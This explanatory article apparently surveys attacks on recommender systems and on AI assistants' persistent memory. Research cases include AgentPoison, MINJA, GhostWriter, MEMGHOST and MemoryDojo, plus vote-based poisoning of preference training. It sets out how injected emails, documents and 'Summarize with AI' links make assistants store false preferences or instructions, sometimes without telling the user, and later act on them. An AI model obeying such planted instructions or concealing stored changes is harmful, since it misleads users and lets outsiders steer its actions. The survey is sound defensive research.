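Even when a system uses the whole history, length is only a rough guide to safety. Ten of the YouTube volunteers shared histories of a few hundred to tens of thousands of viewings. Longer histories generally gave more protection, yet YouTube still showed one account with almost 3,500 viewings a target video nearly 80% of the time. YouTube seemed to favour longer videos, and the targets were longer than the videos it would otherwise have suggested to this person, so the false entries only had to displace those suggestions, not outweigh the whole history. Someone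 who has watched thousands of football matches may likewise have little protection against false entries about kitchen equipment.

Deleting the history can leave the victim more vulnerable. In Zhang and colleagues' router attack on YouTube, far more target videos appeared on the home pages of five accounts with erased histories than on those of four accounts with intact histories. A person who clears their history to get rid of strange recommendations also removes the genuine entries that would weaken the next attack.

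### When honest behaviour confirms a false entry

Dilution also assumes that the attack doesn't affect what the user does afterwards. It may, because people tend to rate towards the prediction they are shown, as Cosley and colleagues found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). Lam and Riedl note that people in the experiment may have changed only their reported ratings, not their opinions. The recommender learns from the ratings either way.

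In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested seven ways of displaying predictions. According to their published appendix, when the researchers raised or lowered a prediction, people's ratings moved in the same direction. They describe the result as contamination of the system's later inputs.

Ana's case shows how this can make a forgery harder to correct. Two false entries in her record raised her predicted rating for the new film from 1.5 to 4.2. Suppose she watches it and would have given it a 2 if she had seen no prediction. That rating, a point below her average, would have been evidence that the system had misjudged her taste. After seeing the 4.2, she instead gives the film a 3, which equals her average and is weaker evidence of the error. If she had given it a 4, her own rating would have supported the false entries.

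Clicks and viewings can have the same effect even if people's opinions don't change, because people mostly choose from what a site shows them. If Ana's home page fills with musicals, she will probably watch a few, and each one becomes a genuine entry in her history. Deleting the two forged ratings would not remove those entries.

Pollution doesn't always sustain itself this way. Ana may dislike the film enough to give it a 1 despite the prediction, and Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions. We don't know how often pollution does sustain itself. Xing and colleagues' volunteers watched their three videos right after the attack, so the experiment couldn't show whether their later choices would have weakened or reinforced the false entries.

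## How does an assistant build a profile of its user, and who can write to it?

A film site can record everything Ana watches, because each viewing is one row in a table. Her conversations with an assistant may run to hundreds of thousands of words, most of them useless by the next day, and the language model itself keeps nothing between conversations. Persistent memory is software around the model that selects parts of these conversations, stores them and adds them to the model's input later.

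### From a conversation to the model's input

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide a memory system into a store, a write function that adds entries to it, and a retrieval function that picks entries to match a request. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write one round of the cycle as

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

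Here $x_t$ is the user's request in session $t$, and $M_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous session. The retrieval function $\rho$ selects the entries $c_t$, and the system adds them to the request before the model runs. When the session ends, the write function $U$ updates the memory from $\tau_t$, the record of the whole session. That record includes any web pages and emails the assistant read, so the memory can contain text that the user never wrote.

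Dash and colleagues identify four events that cause an assistant to store something:

- Someone tells it to, as in "remember that I'm allergic to nuts". The system stores what the instruction specifies.
- The maker's standing instructions tell the model to save useful information, and the model judges that something qualifies. These instructions are often as vague as "save relevant or important information".
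- The conversation ends or grows too long for the model to read at once, so the model summarizes it and stores the summary.
- The assistant finishes a task and writes itself a reusable procedure for the next one.

Many systems find the entries that match a request by turning each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose these have only two, one for travel and one for food. To measure how well an entry matches, the system multiplies each of the request's numbers by the entry's corresponding number and adds the products, as matrix factorization does with users and items. Suppose Ana's request for a flight to Lisbon scores 0.9 for travel and 0.1 for food, and an outsider has planted one of the assistant's memories about her.

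| Entry in Ana's memory | Travel | Food | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Airline X (planted) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Likes aisle seats | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Is learning Portuguese | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Is allergic to nuts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

If the system retrieves the two best matches, one of the two entries the model receives about Ana is false, and her nut allergy, which matters on a flight, is missing. Adding 10,000 true entries about films would not change this, because they would match the request poorly.

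### Facts, summaries, searches and scores

Assistants can store what they learn about a user in several forms, and many products combine them.

| Type | What the system keeps | How it affects an answer | What a false entry looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short, separate statements | The model reads some or all of them | A sentence the user can find and delete |
| Summary of past chats | A description that the system keeps rewriting | The model reads it | A phrase mixed in with true ones |
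| Searchable store | The original chats, emails or files | The model reads the passages that match | A passage that turns up only for related requests |
| Preference model | Numbers learned from the user's feedback | It scores possible answers | A change in the scores, with no text to read |

Yang and colleagues compare five open-source memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts, A-MEM links notes to each other, Graphiti builds a network of people and things, Letta arranges memory in levels, and Memora links general knowledge to records of events. When entries are linked, retrieving one can also retrieve others, so a false entry may reach the model even if it doesn't match the request.

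A preference model is the closest of the four to a recommender. It learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or from choices between two draft answers. A common version gives drafts $A$ and $B$ the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ and predicts that the user will prefer $A$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If a short draft scores 1 and a long one 0, the predicted chance that Ana picks the short one is 73%. Each choice she makes adjusts the scores slightly. When a company pools feedback to train one model for everybody, other users' choices also affect the answers Ana gets. The memory features in the leading assistants work mainly with text rather than scores.

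### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, and by the end of April 2025 Google, Microsoft and Meta were all promoting something similar, according to *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026). The early versions kept lists of facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's first version saved facts only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Saved facts also went out of date. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats, and in June 2026 it released a much more capable version, which can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

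Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can use stored information when writing a web search, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but the summary leaves some things out. A "Sources" list under an answer may show which chats, files or emails contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that this list can also be incomplete.

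Anthropic moved in nearly the opposite direction with Claude. The older version of Claude's memory rewrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The newer one saves separate topics during the conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Subscribers can also ask Claude to search their old chats. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, so it might not keep Ana's nut allergy unless she changes a setting.

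Google's Gemini relies more on the user's other accounts. According to Google's help pages, it can, with permission, use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and activity in Search, Maps and Shopping. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes the main technical problem as fitting this data into the model's input. Gemini 3 could process a million tokens at once, but a person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's solution, "context packing", searches these accounts for each request and selects the most useful pieces to include. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a summary that sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as work and relationships. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can edit or delete the details and see a history of changes.

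Deleting a chat or disconnecting an app doesn't always delete what an assistant learned from it. In ChatGPT and the newer version of Claude, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove a detail that came from Gmail, a Gemini user has to disconnect Gmail and also delete every chat that mentions the detail, because Gemini can still find it in old chats.

Users can also move memories from one company's assistant to another's. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt to paste into the other assistant, requesting a list of everything it has stored, including standing instructions such as "always do X". The user pastes the result into Claude, which splits it into entries. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar process for Gemini, which also accepts whole chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude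 in files of up to 5 gigabytes. Anthropic's prompt requests the date of each memory but not its source, so a memory that an outsider had planted in the first assistant would look like any other in the second.

### Who can write to the profile

Ana is only one of the people whose words or actions can end up in her assistant's memory.

| Writer | Route into the memory |
|---|---|
| The user | Asks the assistant to remember something, edits an entry, or mentions something the system saves |
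| Someone sharing the account | Chats, watches videos or buys things under the user's name |
| Authors of web pages, emails and documents | The assistant reads their text during a task or finds it in a connected account |
| The author of a link | The link opens the assistant with a request already filled in |
| Makers of outside tools | Their tools return text that becomes part of the session record |
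| Another assistant | The user imports its stored memories |
| The provider | Writes the rules for what to save, and its software rewrites summaries |

Some of these people don't know that they are writing to anyone's memory. Venkatachary gives the example of someone who bought concert tickets for a brother's birthday. Gemini might conclude from the receipt that the buyer likes heavy metal and suggest more concerts. It can also mistake one family member's viewing for another's when a household shares a YouTube account. Google found these errors without any attacker involved, but someone who wanted to plant a preference could try to exploit them by sending a convincing receipt.

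Web pages and emails can also contain instructions. *Prompt injection* occurs when an assistant wrongly follows instructions in material it reads. Language models receive the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Dash and colleagues argue that the models can't reliably identify the source of each part. If the assistant follows an injected instruction to save a preference, the result is *memory poisoning*, the insertion of false facts, preferences or instructions into persistent memory.

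A link can do this without hiding anything in a page. Most major assistants accept web addresses that contain a request, so a button labelled "Summarize with AI" can open Ana's assistant with a request to summarize the article and also remember the publisher as a trusted source. Researchers at Microsoft found real companies using such buttons. This closely resembles the forged YouTube requests in Xing and colleagues' experiments, because in both cases the victim's browser sends the attacker's request and the service treats it as the victim's.

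The provider has the most control over the profile. When Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summaries with topics, it moved users' existing memories to the new system. Users who thought Claude had forgotten something had until September 9, 2026 to export the old version. Such a change can alter a profile without anyone being dishonest, since any rewriting involves choices about what to keep.

### How this profile differs from a recommender's

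| | Recommender | Assistant with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | A rating or a click | A sentence |
| Limit on one entry | The ends of the rating scale and the formula | No fixed limit |
| Main evidence about the user's tastes | The choices of many other users | The user's own chats, files and accounts |
| Output | A ranked list | An answer, often with one or two suggestions, or an action |
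| Can the user read the profile? | Rarely | Mostly |
| Does an entry change after storage? | Seldom | The system may rewrite or merge it |

A fake rating of 5 for a film has only one meaning to a recommender, and a formula determines how far it moves a prediction, whereas the effect of a sentence in an assistant's memory depends on how the model interprets it. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests that users might save sentences such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", "Remember that I don't own a car" and "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher". The first is an instruction and the other two are facts, but all three are stored together. A planted entry can be either kind. "Ana has flown with Airline X" might make the assistant slightly more likely to choose that airline, while "always book Airline X" could determine its choice.

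An assistant's output also differs from a recommender's. The two false ratings in Ana's record raised the new film's predicted rating to 4.2, but she would still have seen it in a list with other films. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* that an assistant may offer only one or two options, so being first matters more than in a list. An assistant may also act without showing any options. Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely claims the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice too.

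An assistant's user can spot a false entry in her profile more easily than a recommender's user can. A recommender's profile often consists of numbers that people can't interpret, but Ana can read "prefers Airline X" and notice that she never said it. She has to look, though, and ChatGPT's summary may not include that entry.

### What the comparison predicts

An attacker may need far fewer entries to influence an assistant than a recommender system. Lam and Riedl's smallest attack used 25 accounts with 3,404 ratings each, while one sentence might be enough to change what an assistant recommends. The sentence still has to get into the assistant's memory, be retrieved for a relevant request and affect the answer. If each step had a 50% chance of success, one attempt in eight would succeed. But a company with a poisoned button on a popular page makes a new attempt with every click, at almost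 no cost. At that rate, 1,000 clicks would change the answers about 125 people get.

Most shilling detectors also rely on statistics that an assistant's profile of its user lacks. RDMA, for example, uses a film's average rating, but there is no average to compare with a claim that Ana prefers Airline X. Other people's airline preferences are weak evidence of hers, and unusual entries, such as a nut allergy, are often the most useful. As with profile pollution, there may also be no group of accounts for a detector to find.

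So the main evidence for whether to believe an entry is its source. "Prefers Airline X" is useful if Ana typed it but worthless if it came from the airline's website. An entry's *provenance* is a record of where it came from and who put it there, and Dash and colleagues found no robust way of tracking this in current systems. Features such as ChatGPT's Sources provide part of this record by pointing to a past chat. But if Ana had asked the assistant to summarize the airline's website in that chat, the chat's name wouldn't show whether the preference came from her or from the airline.

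## How well do attacks on an assistant's memory work?

Real companies have tried to plant preferences in AI assistants' memories, as the invented airline did in Ana's case. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found 50 different prompts that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. The researchers found them by checking 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic.

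The companies hid the prompts behind share links and the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. In some prompts they only asked the assistant to cite a website in future, while in the most aggressive ones they told it to memorize advertising copy. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. They didn't need much technical skill, because free tools and website plugins can create the buttons.

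These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the requests, or whether anyone bought something different as a result. In a demonstration with a fictional website, one click put the site on an assistant's list of trusted sources. Microsoft also says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks people had reported against its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. The study has no equivalent of the sales figures that He and colleagues collected for fake reviews on Amazon.

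Laboratory tests can follow a false item through all three stages of an attack: the assistant stores it (*write*), the memory system brings it back for a later request (*retrieve*), and it changes an answer or action (*use*).

Researchers have reported success rates for each of these stages, so a rate of 98% may mean only that the assistant stored something.

### Direct access and ordinary questions

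*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) skips the write stage by letting the attacker add records directly to the memory. The attacker also chooses a trigger, a short phrase that has to appear in the victim's request. Requests are matched with memories using lists of numbers called embeddings, and a program searches for a trigger that gives any request containing it an unusual embedding.

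Suppose the embeddings in Ana's example had a third number, which is close to 0 in everything she normally writes. If the trigger raises it to 1 in both her request and the false record, their match score rises by 1. That increase alone is more than the 0.81 that the planted airline preference scored. Without the trigger, the false record has little in common with her requests, so the assistant doesn't retrieve it.

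Chen and colleagues tested this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that searches health records. False records made up less than 0.1% of the memory. When the request contained the trigger, the agents retrieved a false record 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded end to end 63% of the time. Normal performance fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives a success rate of over 80%, which is close to the retrieval rate but well above the end-to-end rate. A seller would struggle to use this attack, because it requires access to the memory of Ana's assistant and a way to get the trigger into her request.

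*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access to the memory by using only ordinary questions. It assumes that all users share one memory. The assistant stores past questions with its reasoning and uses them as examples when similar questions come up.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks about A and adds a false explanation of why the assistant should look under B. The assistant follows the explanation and stores its own reasoning in memory. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter explanations, until the memory contains a normal-looking question followed by the false reasoning. When someone else asks about A, the assistant retrieves this example and copies its reasoning.

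MINJA got its records stored 98.2% of the time and produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time across a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a general question-answering agent. It resembles a shilling attack more than profile pollution, because the attacker writes to a record that all users share.

AgentPoison and MINJA both assume that the system stores what it receives more or less intact. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many memory systems extract a few facts and rewrite them, which can remove an odd trigger or separate it from the false claim. Its attack uses a trigger that looks like a name, because rewriting tends to preserve names, and links it to the false claim in a single statement. At best, the attack succeeded in 95% of tests.

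### Content the assistant only reads

If each user has a separate memory, an outsider can try to write to it through content the assistant reads. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a user who gives an assistant a document and asks a question about it. The document contains an unrelated rule, which the assistant stores in its memory. When the user later asks for a calendar event, the assistant follows the rule and adds the attacker's account to the guest list.

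Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, planted false information in assistants' memory through emails and calendar invitations. One email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, so that the assistant would later send the colleague's mail to the attacker. Their attack, GhostWriter, rewrites each message until it resembles the requests a user is likely to make, which makes the assistant more likely to retrieve it. They tested 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems with four language models. Each assistant had already processed a simulated week of office work.

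The assistants stored the false information about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which sometimes lost the false information when they transformed what they read for storage. Assistants using ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples instead of facts, were also less likely to act on a false memory. They did so 28–63% of the time, depending on the model.

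Torres and colleagues also tried a standard prompt injection that they had not adapted to later requests. The assistants stored it about as often as GhostWriter's messages, but it changed at most 17% of later responses, largely because the assistants seldom retrieved it. The researchers measured usefulness on ordinary tasks only to test a defence, so they don't show whether the false memories made the assistants worse at other work.

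Dash and colleagues compared two open-source personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, on MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. Both ran GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download. The table shows how often each assistant stored the false item and, when it did, how often the item affected a later session.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: write | Hermes: later effect |
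|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact, with no command | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 44% on Hermes. These rates may differ in normal use. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers supplied the content in a labelled block and told the assistant not to trust it, while a real assistant would fetch the content itself. They also didn't measure how the attacks affected the assistants' other work.

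### One email to a stranger's assistant

In July 2026, news sites reported that a single email could secretly change what an assistant remembered. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced the attack, MEMGHOST, in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They count an attack as successful only if the assistant stores a false item, doesn't reveal this in its reply, and later acts on it.

The attacker can't see the victim's assistant, so they build an imitation with its own mailbox and memory, much as earlier attacks used surrogate recommenders. A language model writes emails to the imitation, and another model scores whether the imitation stored the false item and whether its reply revealed this. The first model then learns to write emails that score well. An email gets full credit for the write stage only if the item is stored in a file that the assistant loads in every session. If the assistant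 would have to search for the item, the score falls by 80%. The training therefore favours emails that make the retrieve stage almost automatic.

Zhang and colleagues trained the attack on 52 cases and tested it on 56 others. The table compares its end-to-end success with that of a plain request to store the item silently. "Background" means the assistant checked the mail on a schedule, without the user present.

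| Model | Plain request, background | MEMGHOST, background | MEMGHOST, user present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 88% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 80% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% | 91% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 75% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11% | 79% | 21% |

In background mode with GPT-5.4, OpenClaw stored the false item in 96% of cases, never revealed it, and acted on it in 88%. With the user present, MiniMax-M2.5 stored the item 98% of the time but kept this hidden only 21% of the time, because it tended to print its reasoning in its replies.

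The 88% depends partly on how the researchers chose their cases. They put the false memory from each of 200 cases directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, then kept only the 108 cases in which it changed the assistant's behaviour. If the attack would have failed in all the others, the success rate across all 200 would have been about 47%. This selection makes sense for testing whether an email can deliver a harmful memory, but it leaves out false memories that would have had no effect on the model. The main results also don't include a separate measure of how well the assistants did their ordinary work.

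OpenClaw had another objection to the test, according to the Russian news report *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026). OpenClaw recommends that a separate agent without access to memory, files or commands read untrusted mail and pass on a summary, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test that setup. OpenClaw also pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhang and colleagues had left out because of its cost. Antipov notes that the challenge tested data theft, not false memories, so it doesn't refute their results.

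### What happens over many later tasks

Most of these studies test the false memory with only one later request, but a real user keeps making requests. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, MemoryDojo, to follow a false item through a series of tasks. It contains 155 series, each with 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking or team messaging. In most runs, the assistant reads the false item in the first task, and the attacker does nothing after that. The attacker wants the assistant to take an action that depends on the type of work, such as sending an email or transferring $10. In travel, the action is recommending a particular hotel, which is close to a push attack.

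The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, in 93 series that each stayed within one type of work. Yang and colleagues had a language model revise the attack's wording for each memory system, using trial runs in a separate environment.

| Memory system | Write | Retrieve, share of later tasks | Use, share of later tasks | Use at least once, share of series | Ordinary tasks completed |
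|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% | 61% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% | 74% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% | 72% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 81% |

The revised wording mattered most at the use stage. With Letta, it raised the attack's success rate in later tasks from 15% to 46%, although the assistant retrieved the false item only slightly more often. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell with the revised wording, from 69% to 54% for Letta and from 72% to 61% for A-MEM.

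When an assistant acts on a false item, the memory system may also store a new copy of it in a record of that action, which then supports the original claim. In about 63% of the later tasks where A-MEM retrieved the false item, the results included at least one of these copies. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies, just as deleting two forged ratings would leave the musicals Ana had watched because of them in her history.

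Yang and colleagues also tested whether a long history of harmless conversations weakens the attack. They loaded each memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations, or about 500 messages, before a series that mixed all four types of work. Every system retrieved the false item less often than in the same series without those conversations. With Letta, the retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack never worked. With Memora, the assistant retrieved the item in 44% of later tasks and acted on it in 5%.

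This qualifies the earlier example, in which 10,000 memories about films couldn't push out the airline preference, because real memory systems are more complicated. Yang and colleagues suggest that in Letta, the existing memories may have influenced what the system put in the summary it always shows the model.

In these runs, the assistants completed ordinary tasks about as well as they did without poisoning. But those using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 became worse at recalling true information from the earlier conversations.

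### Why the success rates differ so widely

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested several earlier attacks under the same conditions. The tests used 300 tasks and paired each of three agent frameworks with each of four memory systems. Each memory already held 1,000 honest entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. With three of the four memory systems, assistants stored GhostWriter's false information in 34–54% of tasks and acted on it in 27–39%. Torres and colleagues had reported about 98% for storing it and 60% for acting on it.

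Zang and colleagues' own attack, PipePoison, changed the answer or action in 73% of tasks. Without an attack, the assistants did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of tasks, so almost none of the effect was due to chance. That baseline doesn't show whether the poisoned assistants remained useful for other work.

| Test | Cases | Write | Retrieve | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostWriter | 16 scenarios | 98% | 57–100% | 60% |
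| MPBench, OpenClaw | 3,240 cases in the full benchmark | 34% | Not separate | 17% of stored items |
| MPBench, Hermes | Same benchmark | 67% | Not separate | 65% of stored items |
| MEMGHOST, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 56 cases | 96% | Not separate | 88% |
| MemoryDojo, revised attack | 93 series | 77–100% | 31–93% of later tasks | 9–46% of later tasks |
| PipePoison | 300 tasks | 76% | 94% | 73% |

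Some of the variation comes from how researchers count successful attacks. In MemoryDojo's long-history test, each series had about 21 later tasks, so the attack on Memora worked at least once in 45% of the series even though it worked in only 5% of the later tasks. The 5% figure is better for estimating how many of Ana's answers an airline could influence, and the 45% figure is better for something that needs to go wrong only once, such as a bank transfer.

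An attack's success also depends on what the user later asks for. An entry about Ana's favourite airline, for example, can't do much when she asks for a recipe. PipePoison's figures imply that when the assistant stored the false item, it later acted on it about 96% of the time, but the test questions came from the subject the attacker had prepared for. MemoryDojo also counts later tasks that have little to do with the false item, and assistants acted on it in only 29–64% of the tasks in which they retrieved it.

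Success rates also vary by model and by attack. A plain request to remember something never worked on GPT-5.4 but worked 79% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast. Against OpenClaw, the simple attacks in MPBench succeeded about 5% of the time, while MEMGHOST, which uses a trained attacker, succeeded 88% of the time. The MEMGHOST test also used a different model and preselected cases, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone.

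A change that helps an attack at one stage can also hurt it at another. Suppose the airline adds words about fares, airports and luggage to its web page so that the stored text will match travel requests. The memory system now has more to summarize, and it may keep the luggage advice but drop the false preference, or keep the preference but drop the words that would have helped retrieval. Zang and colleagues measured both effects in four earlier attacks. Changes meant to improve retrieval lowered the average write rate from 59% to 47%. Rewriting by the memory system lowered the retrieval rate from 93% to 78%.

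None of these tests covers the kind of link Microsoft found. They put the false item in material the assistant reads, whereas the text in a "Summarize with AI" link arrives as if the user had typed it. An assistant has more reason to obey its user than to obey a web page, so the links might work more often. But the companies' prompts were simple, and a provider can look for them in incoming links. The main 2026 tests also used research systems and open-source assistants, not the built-in memories of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot.

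### Does a more eager memory make attacks easier?

Dash and colleagues conclude that assistants become easier to poison as they write and retrieve memories more freely. Hermes has a broader rule about what to save. It also condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, and an attacker can easily trigger this. It then loads the stored memory into every new session. In MPBench, OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the model searched for them.

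That comparison involves only two assistants, which differ in several ways. When Zhang and colleagues ran MEMGHOST on the same two assistants with GPT-5.4, the difference disappeared. In background mode, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on Hermes and 88% on OpenClaw. OpenClaw also loads certain files in every session, and MEMGHOST's training rewarded emails that got the false item into such files. A cautious search feature gives little protection against this, because the assistant loads those files without searching for them.

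MemoryDojo separates storage from retrieval more clearly. In its results, storing items readily did little harm when retrieval was narrow. Graphiti stored the false item every time but retrieved it in only 31% of later tasks, and the attack worked less often on it than on any other system. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but returns only short facts about relationships between people and things, which can leave out the false instruction. Mem0 was the most selective about what it stored, yet the attack worked more than twice as often on it as on Graphiti.

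An attack has more chances to succeed when the assistant retrieves the false item often, but the model still has to act on it. When Yang and colleagues ran Letta with GLM-5.3-Flash, the assistant retrieved the false item in every later task but acted on it in only 15%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it retrieved the item in only 72% of tasks but acted on it in 46%.

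## Can a crowd of fake users still corrupt everyone's assistant?

Most attacks on an assistant's memory harm one person at a time, while a shilling attack can affect many people at once. But assistants also learn from many users when companies train models on user feedback, when agents share what they have learned, and when they recommend products or rely on a recommender. In these cases, an attacker can influence the answers Ana gets without putting anything in her account.

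### How a heart becomes training data

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart reactions that users can add to its answers:

1. Label each answer 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not.
2. Train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a heart.
3. Have the chatbot write four answers to a prompt, score them, and train it towards the best one.
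4. Do the same with reward models for helpfulness and safety, so that hearts aren't the only goal.

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so Meta selected the training data to include 100,000 hearts among a million examples. The rarity of hearts could help an attacker, because an account that gives one to every answer produces as many as about 1,000 ordinary users who each receive the same number of answers. Similarly, fake ratings can easily promote a new film because it has few real ones.

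Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to correct for users who disliked proper refusals. But a safety reward would not penalize an answer just for recommending a particular airline.

Training on hearts had side effects even when users gave them honestly. In a live test, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

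### What one user's votes can do

Researchers had already shown that false preference data can change a model. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), earlier attacks such as *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench* (both 2024) typically assumed that the attacker could write both the question and the answer. An ordinary user can only write the question and vote on the model's reply.

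Hillel and colleagues got around this by asking the model to flip a coin, then say that a "wag" is an African jungle animal if it came up heads, or that no such species exists if it came up tails. The attacker then upvoted the false answer and downvoted the true one. The coin flip matters because the attacker can't upvote the false answer if the model never gives it, and training can't make that answer more likely if the model always gives it.

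The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from simulated attacks. Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags over the true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack without the added question mostly made the model unsure. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

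The attack also worked with false financial news, such as a report of a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% with none. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because most honest feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counter the false claim. Lam and Riedl's attack on MovieLens had a similar advantage, since a million ratings of other films did little to protect a film with only 17.

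The results were much weaker when the model answered freely. It went back to its original answers about wags and the news, and even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With the usual 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs skipped a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. This is more worrying than the result about wags, because the model already knew how to write such code and the votes only had to make it more common.

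The training method mattered too. Hillel and colleagues mostly used one that learns from single votes. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the false choice appeared only about 11% of the time. That effect is several times smaller than with the first method, though they call the two comparable.

### Would a hundred votes be enough at a large company?

Those hundred examples all reached the training data, but a company can make that harder by training on only a random sample of votes. Suppose a service with a billion users collects 10 million votes a week and trains on a random million. An attacker would then need about 1,000 votes to get 100 into training. That is still a tiny attack, and unless the company limits votes per account, it might not require fake users.

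Other filters could do more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta considered user signals too noisy to be the main reward and relied primarily on trained annotators. It also removed prompts that were too similar, which might eliminate most of a hundred coin-flip prompts about the same animal. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations selected for training. This cap resembles a simple version of Resnick and Sami's influence limit, but it applies to characters instead of users, so an attacker could spread fake accounts across many characters.

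This kind of monitoring can detect when a chatbot has been trained too hard on a reward model's scores. The reward model rated the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's 71% of the time on prompts from users, but only 44% of the time on internal prompts. In a live test, a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overtrained the chatbot in this way, and they now treat such a gap between the two percentages as a warning. But a false claim about one product would barely change either percentage, just as Lam and Riedl's attacks barely changed the average error over all films.

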